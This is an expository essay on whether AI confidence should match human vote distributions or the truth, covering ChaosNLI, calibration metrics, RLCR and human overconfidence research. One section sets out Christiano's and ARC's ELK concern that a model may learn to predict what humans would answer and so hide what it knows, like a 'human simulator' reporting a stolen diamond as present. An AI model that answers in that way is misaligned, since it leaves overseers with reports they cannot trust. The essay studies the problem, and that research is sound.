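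A 60/40 vote looks the same whichever of these produced it. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) criticizes the habit of grouping them all as "human label variation".

### Two datasets with many votes per item

Much of the research on this view relies on two datasets. One is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It contains 511,400 labels for 10,000 photographs, or about 51 per image, from 2,571 online workers who sorted them into ten categories, such as cat, deer and ship. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which suited the researchers because people rarely disagree about sharp images. Even so, people largely agree about most of the photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports uncertainty scores below 0.1 for more than 80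 percent of them.

The other dataset, ChaosNLI, covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. They chose 3,113 of these from SNLI and MNLI because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label. The other 1,532 are the entire development set of αNLI, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

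One SNLI sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. Half of the 100 new annotators judged that this entails the person is "falling to safety", and half chose neutral. Another sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but only 7 of the 100 new ones did. The majority label changed for 25 percent of the selected SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. Five votes are therefore often too few to find the majority answer on a divisive question, let alone the distribution of answers.

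Both datasets record fast judgments. ChaosNLI annotators took a median of 10 to 13 seconds per item, and CIFAR-10H workers, told to be quick as well as accurate, took about 15 minutes for 200 images. So neither dataset shows how much of the spread would remain if people had longer to think.

### A perfect predictor that fails the test

Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI to show what goes wrong when one measures calibration against the majority label. They imagine an oracle that knows the votes on every item and outputs their shares. Its top answer always equals the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every group of predictions, and the gap in each group is 1 minus its confidence. Its ECE is therefore

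ECE = 1 − (average share of votes for the majority answer).

If every question splits 60/40, this gives the 0.4 from the first section. Four questions with majorities of 100, 80, 60 and 60 percent would give (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.25.

On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle's ECE was also 0.25, so the average majority was about 75 percent. Baan and colleagues compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which they trained on SNLI in the usual way. RoBERTa missed the majority label on 26 percent of the pairs, but its ECE was only 0.14. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.03.

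The size of the effect depends on how much the questions divide people. Nie and colleagues selected these SNLI pairs because they did. In a pilot with 100 pairs on which the original annotators were unanimous, the entropy of the new votes (a measure of how evenly they are split) averaged 0.31, against 0.80 for the selected pairs. The oracle's ECE would be much smaller on a dataset made up mostly of such easy pairs.

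The problem here comes less from ECE itself than from using the majority label. If we instead grade the oracle against the answer of one randomly chosen person per question, then on a hundred questions with a 60/40 split it will match about 60 answers with a confidence of 0.6, which is perfect calibration. This test is still too lenient, because a predictor that always predicts the base rate would also pass. Baan and colleagues therefore want the predicted shares to be right for each question separately, and propose measures for this.

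One could object that the oracle really is underconfident if its confidence is meant to be the probability that its top answer is the majority answer. When 60 of 100 randomly chosen people say "true", the chance that most of the population would say "true" is about 98 percent (assuming that all population shares were equally likely beforehand), so a confidence of 0.6 is far too low.

In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) accept that both kinds of number are useful, but say that a single distribution can't express both, just as a single 0.5 couldn't in Alice's case. They recommend using the distribution for human variation and estimating the model's error separately, for example by training another module to predict when the model is wrong. The previous section's case for deferring to a person depends on this second estimate.

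Singh and colleagues seem to confuse disagreement among people with a model's uncertainty. They say that when people split 60–40, a model that is "60% confident" is more valuable than one that reports certainty. But a model that has learned the split exactly can predict it with complete confidence.

### How much of the spread is error

The most common objection is that observed disagreement includes mistakes, which a model that reproduces the spread will also reproduce. Plank and Baan both acknowledge this problem, and Plank co-wrote *VariErr NLI*, which provides some of the best evidence for it.

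For that study, three master's students in computational linguistics and the first author labeled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, each of them reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reasons for it during the review. By this standard, 188 of the 500 items (37.6 percent) had at least one wrong label.

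| Labels that count | Average number of different labels per item | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author still accepts the reason | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those whose reason most of the other three accept | 1.28 | 0.69 |

If everyone had agreed, each item would have one label, so the original labels included an average of 0.76 extra per item. The authors' own review removed about a third of these, and their colleagues' review removed nearly two thirds. I put more weight on the first figure, because discarding the labels that most colleagues reject is close to majority voting, the practice in dispute.

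Even the authors' own review is an imperfect test. Chew and colleagues analyzed the same data, which came from only four annotators, and found that some annotators rejected their earlier labels much more often than others did, while the choice of item made almost no difference. The error count therefore partly reflects how strict each annotator is with their own labels.

Defenders of the view can reply that the spread is reproducible, so it isn't an accident of who happened to label the items. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels from a second, separate crowd for each of 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. On a distance measure that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, the two crowds were between 0.04 and 0.07 apart, while the best language models of the time were more than 0.2 away from the first crowd.

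The answers may still contain mistakes, because two crowds can make the same mistake equally often. If a tenth of hurried readers confuse cents with dollars, a tenth of each crowd will do so. Nie and colleagues screened their workers and kept testing them on items with near-unanimous answers, and the workers still got about 8 percent of these wrong. A 92/8 vote in ChaosNLI could therefore consist of one good answer and some slips, but slips at this rate can't explain a 50/50 vote. In some other tasks, most of the disagreement is error. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes annotators who disagreed because they had trouble imagining an alternative scenario, although usually only one label was correct.

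How much slips in human answers matter depends on what the predictor is for. A forecast of how a crowd will vote tomorrow needs to include them, since tomorrow's crowd will make them too. But slips contaminate predictions of considered judgments, and no one can remove them until people recheck their answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) takes the sensible middle position of not classifying observed variation as signal or noise in advance.

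### Whose answers count

The distribution also depends on who answers. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would call a comment offensive. A sample with equal numbers from both groups gives 60 percent. The figure rises to 78 percent if four fifths of the sample come from the first group, and falls to 42 percent if four fifths come from the second. A model can match any of these overall percentages exactly and still be badly wrong about both groups.

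Baan and colleagues (2022) concede that no single population's distribution is universally correct, and that an average can misrepresent the groups within it. But this problem is worse for majority labels. In the example, the majority label flips from "offensive" to "not offensive" when the sample changes, and the label doesn't show that the vote was close. In practice, researchers can address the problem by stating which population the forecast is about and recording who the annotators were. Baan and colleagues (2024) add that one should also know how the annotators were recruited, what guidelines and incentives they had, and how focused they were.

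Reproducing the spread of human answers probably matters more for some questions than for others. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive. By contrast, according to *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), researchers haven't linked demographic factors to differences in how people interpret the unstated connection between two sentences.

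### An average that nobody holds

If 60 people are sure that a claim is true and 40 are sure that it is false, nobody in the group thinks the claim has a 0.6 probability of being true. But 0.6 is still the best available forecast of whether a randomly chosen member will call it true. It may be a poor forecast for a particular member, Alice, because her other answers might show which side she usually takes.

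One response is to model each person's answers separately. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) cites Jury Learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and co-authors that trains on individual judgments without first reducing them to a single label. This keeps information about individuals that an average would lose, and if the individual predictions are good, they can still be averaged over any group. However, Jiang and de Marneffe point out that such methods require a record of which annotator gave each label, which datasets often omit.

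Jiang and de Marneffe also doubt that a distribution is always the best way to represent disagreement. The same split can come from an ambiguous sentence or from annotators' habits, and some uses need a definite answer, such as whether a fact-checking system should flag a statement. They therefore also trained a model to output every label that applies, without the share of annotators who chose each. For the stadium, it would ideally output both entailment and contradiction. This is easier to interpret, but a moderator deciding whether to delete a comment may want to know whether 5 or 45 percent of readers would object to her decision, which she can't learn from a list of labels.

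## The case for tying confidence to the truth instead of to people

A moderator who wants to know how many readers will object to her decision needs a forecast of people's judgments. But someone who asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together wants to know whether they are safe and how likely the model is to be wrong, not how many people would say yes. On this view, a system that people rely on should state the probability that its answer is correct, and human opinion is at most evidence about that. A model that copies people's confidence will also copy their mistakes, including their mistakes about how much they know. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that in fields such as medicine and law, accuracy isn't enough and a model must also communicate its uncertainty.

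### Two good forecasts that disagree

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether Rome or New York lies farther north, and 80 of them say New York. Rome is farther north by about one degree of latitude. A calibrated predictor of people's answers puts 0.8 on New York, while a calibrated model that tries to answer correctly might put 0.95 on Rome. The probabilities differ because the first is the chance that a person says New York and the second is the chance that Rome is correct.

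The table gives the squared error of each forecast under both targets. For the second target it is the average over the 100 people.

| Probability given to Rome | Error against the truth | Error against a random person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (predictor of people) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 (model that answers) | 0.0025 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 (no opinion) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each model does much worse than an uninformative guess at predicting the other's target. The 2018 predictor with access to all the true answers had the same problem with people's judgments. A user might mistake one number for the other and read a prediction of 0.8 for people's judgments as the probability that New York is farther north. A user with both numbers, correctly labeled, is better off than with either alone, because he can see by comparing them that the answer most people would give is probably wrong.

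The choice between predicting the truth and predicting considered judgments matters most on questions that careful people also get wrong. The two targets coincide on the question about Rome because, as supporters of predicting considered judgments could point out, nobody proposed copying snap answers, and nearly all of the 100 people would say Rome if they had an atlas. But in the 2018 pilot study, a few minutes of research left people more overconfident about political claims than they were before.

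### How well people know what they know

Psychologists have studied people's confidence for decades, mostly with general-knowledge questions that offer two answers. Participants pick one and state a probability between 0.5 and 1 that it is right. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), answers assigned a probability of 0.7 are typically right about 60 percent of the time, and those assigned 0.9 about 75 percent. Answers that participants called certain were wrong about 20 percent of the time, yet participants trusted these answers enough to bet money on them.

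People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested it with 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants, or whether Rome or Tokyo is farther from Melbourne. Some earlier studies had called a question hard if many participants got it wrong, which exaggerates the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff instead assumed that similar quantities are harder to tell apart, so they divided the larger quantity in each comparison by the smaller one and called the half of the questions with the higher ratios easy. The participants got 81.4 percent of the easy questions right and 57.8 percent of the hard ones.

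| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untrained people | 74.1% | 68.4% | 0.37 |
| 15 people with earlier calibration training | 64.8% | 66.7% | 0.30 |
| 8 experts on the subject | 68.2% | 75.0% | 0.60 |

Sensitivity is the rise in average confidence from the hard to the easy questions, divided by the rise in the share of correct answers. It should be 1. For the untrained people it was 0.37, so when their accuracy rose by ten percentage points, their confidence rose by less than four. Ten of the twelve were underconfident on the easy questions, although the group as a whole was overconfident. When they wrote 0.5 on an easy question, meaning a pure guess, they were right 60 percent of the time.

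The eight experts, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, knew that people tend to be overconfident, and all of them overcorrected and became underconfident. They were better than the others at distinguishing hard questions from easy ones, but still far from perfect. Lowering one's confidence on every question is relatively easy, but it doesn't help much with knowing which questions to lower it on. Temperature scaling has the same limitation, since no single temperature can make a model less confident on hard questions and more confident on easy ones.

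Some people show little or no overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* mentions expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters. They all get regular feedback on their judgments, but people who rate political claims or research papers usually don't.

### Is the hard-easy effect an artefact?

Some psychologists believe the hard-easy effect has little to do with how people think. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe several ways it could arise from statistics alone.

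A confidence scale that runs from 0.5 to 1 can make people look miscalibrated even if their underlying beliefs are perfectly calibrated. If they use the scale a little carelessly, those who are guessing and should write 0.5 can only err upwards, while those who know the answer and should write 1 can only err downwards. Average confidence will therefore be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

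Luck can produce the same pattern. Imagine four people who are each 75 percent confident on average and would get 75 percent right in the long run. On a short test, two get 80 percent and the other two get 70 percent. The lucky pair looks underconfident and the unlucky pair overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's ratios avoid this problem because the questions are sorted before anyone answers them, but the ratios don't remove the effect of the scale's ends. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also acknowledged that their result can be seen as a regression effect, which appears whenever confidence follows difficulty less closely than accuracy does.

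Overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. People who write quizzes like surprising answers, as in the question about Rome and New York. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from selected question sets with 35 from sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Average confidence was 73 percent in both groups, but participants got 64 percent of the selected questions right and 72 percent of the random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. Critics of earlier comparisons had objected that the random questions were simply easier. When Juslin and colleagues compared harder sets matched for difficulty, with about 65 percent of answers correct, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. So selection explains a good part of the overconfidence,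 though apparently not all of it.

For 17 of the random samples, from their own laboratory, they also estimated how much of the hard-easy effect would remain after correcting for luck and for the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so the remaining effect could be zero or still substantial. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, used a mathematical argument to conclude that judges of every type will show the effect in almost all cases. We can therefore learn very little about people's psychology from finding the effect in their data.

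This dispute matters more to psychologists than to people who build judgment predictors. A predictor learns from the numbers participants write down. If those numbers are too high on hard questions because people can only err upwards from 0.5, the predictor will still learn them. Averaging over many participants won't cancel errors that all go in the same direction.

The finding about question selection matters more. It suggests that people's confidence is about right for typical questions but too high for misleading ones. Users probably don't ask a model typical questions, since they can answer many of those themselves. Fact-checkers presumably pick claims that might mislead someone, so a set of political statements they have checked would contain more misleading claims than a random sample.

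### Answering honestly or predicting the answer

Anyone with an atlas can correct the people who chose New York, but Paul Christiano worries about questions that people can't check in his 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagines an AI that learns both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. It learns to answer from questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, Christiano wants it to mention the merger when someone asks.

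He points out that the AI could learn from this training either to answer honestly, to the best of its knowledge, or to predict how a human would answer. Both policies do well in training. But later, on questions that a human couldn't have answered alone, the second policy gives the human's mistaken answer even if the AI has the information to do better.

A calibration test on the training questions wouldn't reveal whether the AI had learned to predict the truth or to predict human answers. The human answers to those questions are correct, so both policies would produce the same forecasts and the same reliability diagram. To distinguish them, one would have to test the AI on questions that people get wrong but whose answers someone can check.

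Christiano gives two reasons why training might favor predicting people. First, human answers contain predictable errors. Suppose people answered 1,000 training questions and made 50 such errors. A perfect predictor of those people would match every answer, while a perfectly honest and knowledgeable model would disagree with 50, so training would favor the predictor. Second, an AI whose task already involves predicting people can reuse that ability, but it may need something new to translate its knowledge into plain language. However, honest answering might be simple and natural for a model to learn. Christiano's impression was that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect this, while many alignment researchers are very skeptical.

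The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the problem using a diamond watched by a camera. The camera shows the same picture of the diamond in two situations, but in the second the diamond is gone. When asked whether the diamond is still there, a "human simulator" answers "yes" both times, because a person looking at the picture would say so. A "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out, answers "no" in the second situation. The simulator's confident "yes" is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the person's answer, even when the diamond is gone.

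One proposal in the prize results was to reward models whose answers vary more, since the translator distinguishes between situations that look identical to a human. Christiano had suggested a different change to the training algorithm, but he didn't think he had succeeded. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with him, found numerous problems with the idea and ways to patch some of them. Christiano still believed that something like iterated amplification would be necessary. His position combines the two views, since it holds that the human answers should improve until there is much less difference between predicting them and telling the truth.

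### Training a model to state its chance of being right

Training a model's confidence against the truth is fairly straightforward when someone can check the answers. In an early example, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to output a confidence level for its own answers. Damani and colleagues describe the training target as the model's measured accuracy, so a model that got 70 percent of the relevant questions right should learn to output 70 percent.

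Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, have the model produce its own training examples in three steps:

1. The model answers each of 20,000 questions 100 times. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and counts how often each one occurs.
2. A statistical correction converts these frequencies into probabilities of being right. If answers that occur in 70 percent of the attempts are correct only 55 percent of the time, 0.70 becomes 0.55.
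3. The model trains on its answers with a phrase attached, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", depending on the corrected probability.

After training, the model gives an answer and a confidence in one attempt. On a set of questions about social situations, Llama-3B's most confident answers were then right 83 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when the researchers simply prompted it for its confidence. Hager and colleagues describe the loss in overall accuracy as small. It was about 3 points on these questions, but on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama-3B fell from 61 to 53 percent, which is not a small loss.

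Damani and colleagues build the confidence into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and bluffing is free. Their method, RLCR, asks the model for an answer y and a confidence q, and subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

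where c is 1 if y matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is then

p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − q)².

Whatever the answer, the model does best by setting q = p, which gives an average score of p². This grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer that is most likely to be right. If "Rome" has a 0.95 probability of being right and "New York" has 0.05, answering "Rome" with confidence 0.95 scores about 0.90 on average, while answering "New York" with confidence 0.05 scores almost nothing.

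This wouldn't work with log loss as the penalty, even though log loss is a proper scoring rule. A model with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it reported its confidence honestly. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, which removes this incentive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the warning about log loss and presents RLCR as a drop-in replacement for the usual reward.

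Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the answer would often be uncertain. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
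|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model with the usual reward had an ECE of 0.37 and was wrong 37 percent of the time, as would be expected if it claimed certainty about almost everything. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its ECE to 0.34.

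But a model can have an ECE as low as RLCR's 0.03 without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62 percent of the time and always stated 62 percent confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. On the other datasets, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was still 21 points, and Damani and colleagues note that it could be highly confident in several answers that contradict each other.

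Two evaluations from 2026 suggest that numbers also express a model's confidence more reliably than words do, at least without special training. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether phrases like "I think" indicate a stable level of confidence in 13 models. They measured a model's confidence by how rarely its other attempts at the same question contradicted the statement. For GPT-5, the confidence level that a phrase indicated on one dataset was off by an average of 0.11 for new questions from that dataset and 0.26 for questions from a different one.

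Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models, including GPT-5.4, a set of probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system and asked them to choose a description such as "very likely". The models usually chose the same description for the same input, but their choices matched the probabilities poorly, and supplying the key statistics directly didn't fix this. A calibrated forecast can therefore lose its calibration when a language model puts it into words.

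### When there is no answer key

RLCR's reward contains the term c, so someone has to decide whether the answer is correct. For a question of taste, like which of two poems is better, there may be no fact to check beyond what people think. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discusses learning human values by asking people about them, and warns that limited knowledge and biases affect their answers. It suggests that asking people which option they prefer in light of a particular argument may work better than just asking which they prefer. That would improve the judgments, but the target would still be what people think.

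The answer key for factual questions can also be a human judgment, as with the fact-checkers' verdicts on the Politifact statements. In a post about truthful AI, Evans concedes that we might still count a system as truthful if it repeats an expert consensus that happens to be false.

If the answer key is fallible, training on it brings back Christiano's problem. Suppose fact-checkers are wrong about 5 percent of statements. A model that classifies every statement correctly with full confidence will match the key 95 percent of the time, and the Brier penalty will push its confidence down to 0.95, which is tolerable. But a model that can also predict which verdicts are mistaken gets the full reward by repeating those mistakes, so a method meant to reward correctness instead rewards predicting what fact-checkers will say.

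The case for tying confidence to the truth is therefore strongest where the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as with the latitude of Rome or whether it rains tomorrow. The Portman claim depends partly on judgment. The employment figures are a matter of record, but the fact-checker's verdict also involves deciding which month to start counting from.

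## How a match with human uncertainty can be measured

A researcher can check in an atlas whether Rome is farther north than New York, but checking a forecast that 60 percent of people would call the Portman claim true means asking people, deciding how many to ask, and choosing how to compare their votes with the forecast. Grading the forecast against the majority label doesn't work, because even a predictor that knew every vote would fail that test. Researchers have proposed several replacements, which measure different things, and some need far more votes than others.

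### Three measures for a single question

For a given question, let f_c be the probability the model assigns to answer c, and π_c the share of people who chose c. Baan and colleagues compare the two in three ways.

The first measure is the entropy difference, H(f) − H(π), where H(f) = −Σ f_c log f_c. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. A negative difference therefore means that the model's distribution is more concentrated than the human distribution.

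The ranking score is the share of questions on which the model ranks all the answers in the same order as the votes. It is stricter than accuracy, which depends only on the top answer.

The third measure is the total variation distance, or half the summed absolute differences:

distance = ½ Σ_c |f_c − π_c|.

The total variation distance between the forecast and the human votes runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. With 100 voters, a distance of 0.2 means that 20 of them would have to change their vote to make the shares equal the forecast.

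Suppose 60 of 100 people judge that one sentence follows from another, 30 choose neutral and 10 see a contradiction. The table compares three invented forecasts with these votes, using base-2 logarithms.

| Forecast (follows / neutral / contradicts) | Entropy difference | Same ranking? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | −0.41 | yes | 0.20 |
| 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | +0.26 | yes | 0.20 |
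| 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0 | no | 0.50 |

For the first forecast, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20. The second is just as far from the votes but errs in the opposite direction, which only the entropy difference shows. The third has exactly the right entropy but the answers in reverse order. Baan and colleagues consider the distance the strictest and most informative of the three measures, because it is zero only if every share is right.

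They applied all three to RoBERTa on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, before and after temperature scaling.

| Measure | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Average distance | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average size of the entropy difference | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Temperature scaling almost solved the problem as measured by ECE, but it barely changed the average distance. It can't change the ranking score, because it keeps the answers in the same order. The average entropy difference went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain on average. Both very bad and nearly perfect forecasts became rarer, as one would expect from flattening every forecast by the same factor, including those for questions on which people agree.

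The comparison is a little unfair to temperature scaling. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, that gave the lowest ECE on the test data itself. The ECE of 0.03 is therefore a best case, and the distance might have been below 0.22 if they had chosen the temperature to minimize it.

To find out how small the errors could realistically be, they also built two human predictors. For each question, each predictor's forecast was the split of votes in a random sample of 20 of the 100 human votes. The two predictors' errors had almost the same distribution (0.02 apart in total variation distance). The distribution of RoBERTa's errors was 0.50 away from that of the first human predictor, and 0.45 away after temperature scaling. On a question that splits 60/30/10, I calculate that a 20-vote forecast would be off by about 0.10 on average. The human predictors' errors look slightly smaller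 than they should, because the 20 votes are among the 100 used to grade the forecast.

### Is the distance a proper scoring rule?

Baan and colleagues also say that their distance, unlike ECE, is a proper scoring rule, which would mean that no forecast has a better expected score than an honest one. One can test this with a single vote. If one person votes for answer k, the "shares" are 1 for k and 0 for everything else. The other answers have a total probability of 1 − f_k, so the distance is

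½ [(1 − f_k) + (1 − f_k)] = 1 − f_k.

The average distance over the people who might have voted is 1 − Σ π_k f_k. For the 60/30/10 question, an honest forecast has an expected distance of 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, while a forecast that puts everything on the most popular answer has an expected distance of 0.40. The honest forecast does worse, so the distance isn't proper. Against single votes, it equals one minus the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery criticized for encouraging exaggeration. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that for questions with two answers, the best forecast under this score is always 0 or 1.

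The Brier score doesn't have this fault. Its expected value against a single vote is

Σ (f_c − π_c)² + 1 − Σ π_c²,

and only the first term depends on the forecast. On the same question, honesty scores 0.54 and putting everything on the top answer scores 0.80.

This hardly undermines the results for RoBERTa, because those forecasts were graded against 100 votes. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, study how to compare a forecast with a limited number of observations. They call a distance k-proper if forecasting the true distribution gives the smallest average distance from the shares among k random observations. The squared distance behind the Brier score is k-proper for every k, and so is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π_c log(π_c / f_c), which corresponds to log loss. Several other popular distances are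 not k-proper for small k and only approach that property as k grows.

The total variation distance between a forecast and a small sample of votes can also favor a forecast that differs from the true share. If 70 percent of people would call a statement true and five of them vote, the expected distance is 0.173 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.167 for a forecast of 0.8, so the less accurate forecast scores better. An answer that 10 percent of people favor gets no votes in 59 percent of such samples, so the best forecast for it is zero. With 100 votes on a two-answer question, the best forecast is within one percentage point of the true share.

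The claim is therefore wrong in general, though the error is harmless on ChaosNLI. The error matters elsewhere because most datasets have only a few votes per item and the distance is still in use. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (July 2026) reports double this distance as "Manhattan Distance", next to a Brier score computed against the vote shares. For ranking models, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend a k-proper measure, since it can be hard to tell whether k is large enough for the other measures.

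### Grading against a randomly chosen person

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep the standard definition of calibration and change what counts as the correct answer. A model is true-label calibrated if

P(Ỹ = ĉ(X) | confidence in ĉ(X) = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where ĉ(X) is the model's top answer to question X and Ỹ is the answer of a randomly drawn person. Among predictions made with confidence 0.8, a random person should agree with 80 percent. (The name is unfortunate, since the "true label" is one person's opinion and may be false.) To measure it, they draw one answer per question from the recorded votes, compute the ECE with 15 groups, and average the result over 100 such draws.

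An artificial example from the same paper shows how far this measure can differ from the usual ECE. The data fall into three clusters. People agree completely about two of them and split 70/30 on the third, so its majority label is always the same. Temperature scaling against the majority labels reduced the ordinary ECE from 3.25 to 1.11 percent but raised the error against randomly drawn answers from 6.26 to 9.64 percent. After scaling, the error against randomly drawn answers was concentrated in the third cluster.

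This puts Tao's group at odds with Baan's, who reject measures that group questions by the model's output because the boundaries between groups are arbitrary and errors within a group can cancel. Tao and colleagues accept that disagreement leaves no single correct label, but they keep the grouped measure because it captures the overconfidence that users experience, and users usually see one answer per prediction, not a hundred. They also report the Brier score and log loss, and their theoretical analysis uses the gap between the model's confidence and the vote share on each example, which is close to what Baan's group asks for.

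In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) provides some evidence on this dispute by training the same language model on ChaosNLI with different targets and comparing several measures. "Softened" labels here are majority labels with the same amount of probability moved to the other answers for every question.

| Training target | ECE against the majority label | Grouped error against vote shares | Brier score against vote shares | Entropy correlation |
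|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| Softened majority labels | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.46 |
| Shares of 100 votes | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.64 |

The first model is the best by the ordinary ECE, and the other two are tied. But the first model matches people worst by the Brier score. The grouped error in the third column agrees with the Brier score, so using the majority label distorts the ordinary ECE more than grouping does here.

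But the last column supports the argument of Baan's group. It shows how closely the model's entropy follows the entropy of the votes, or roughly whether the model is less certain about questions that divide people. Softening the labels nearly halved the grouped error but did not improve this measure. The softened model is less confident everywhere, which is right on average but doesn't help a user identify which questions to be careful with.

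I would therefore rank models by their Brier score against the votes and use a grouped measure only to check whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The entropy correlation is useful but not sufficient alone, because a model could match the entropy of the votes on every question and still get every answer wrong.

### How many votes a test needs

A vote share is only an estimate of the population's share. If a share p of the population would give an answer and k people vote, the standard error of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/k), which is largest for an even split. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the observed shares and a perfect forecast, which is 50/50 when the population is evenly divided.

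| Votes per question | Standard error of a vote share | Average distance of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With five votes per question, a perfect forecast would score about 0.22, as temperature-scaled RoBERTa did with a hundred. Adding more questions doesn't lower this floor, because a distance is never negative and so the noise can't cancel. Sampling noise also raises the expected Brier score against vote shares, but it adds the same amount, (1 − Σ π_c²)/k, for every forecast, so comparisons between models remain fair.

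The number of votes needed for training also depends on the measure. Kohli found that training on shares from about 10 votes per question gave 87 to 95 percent of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 votes gave. The entropy correlation needed 20 to 50 votes. Kohli attributes this to KL divergence depending mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the small shares. Kohli also trained on 80 of the votes and tested on the other 20, to avoid grading a model on votes it had learned from, and the conclusions held.

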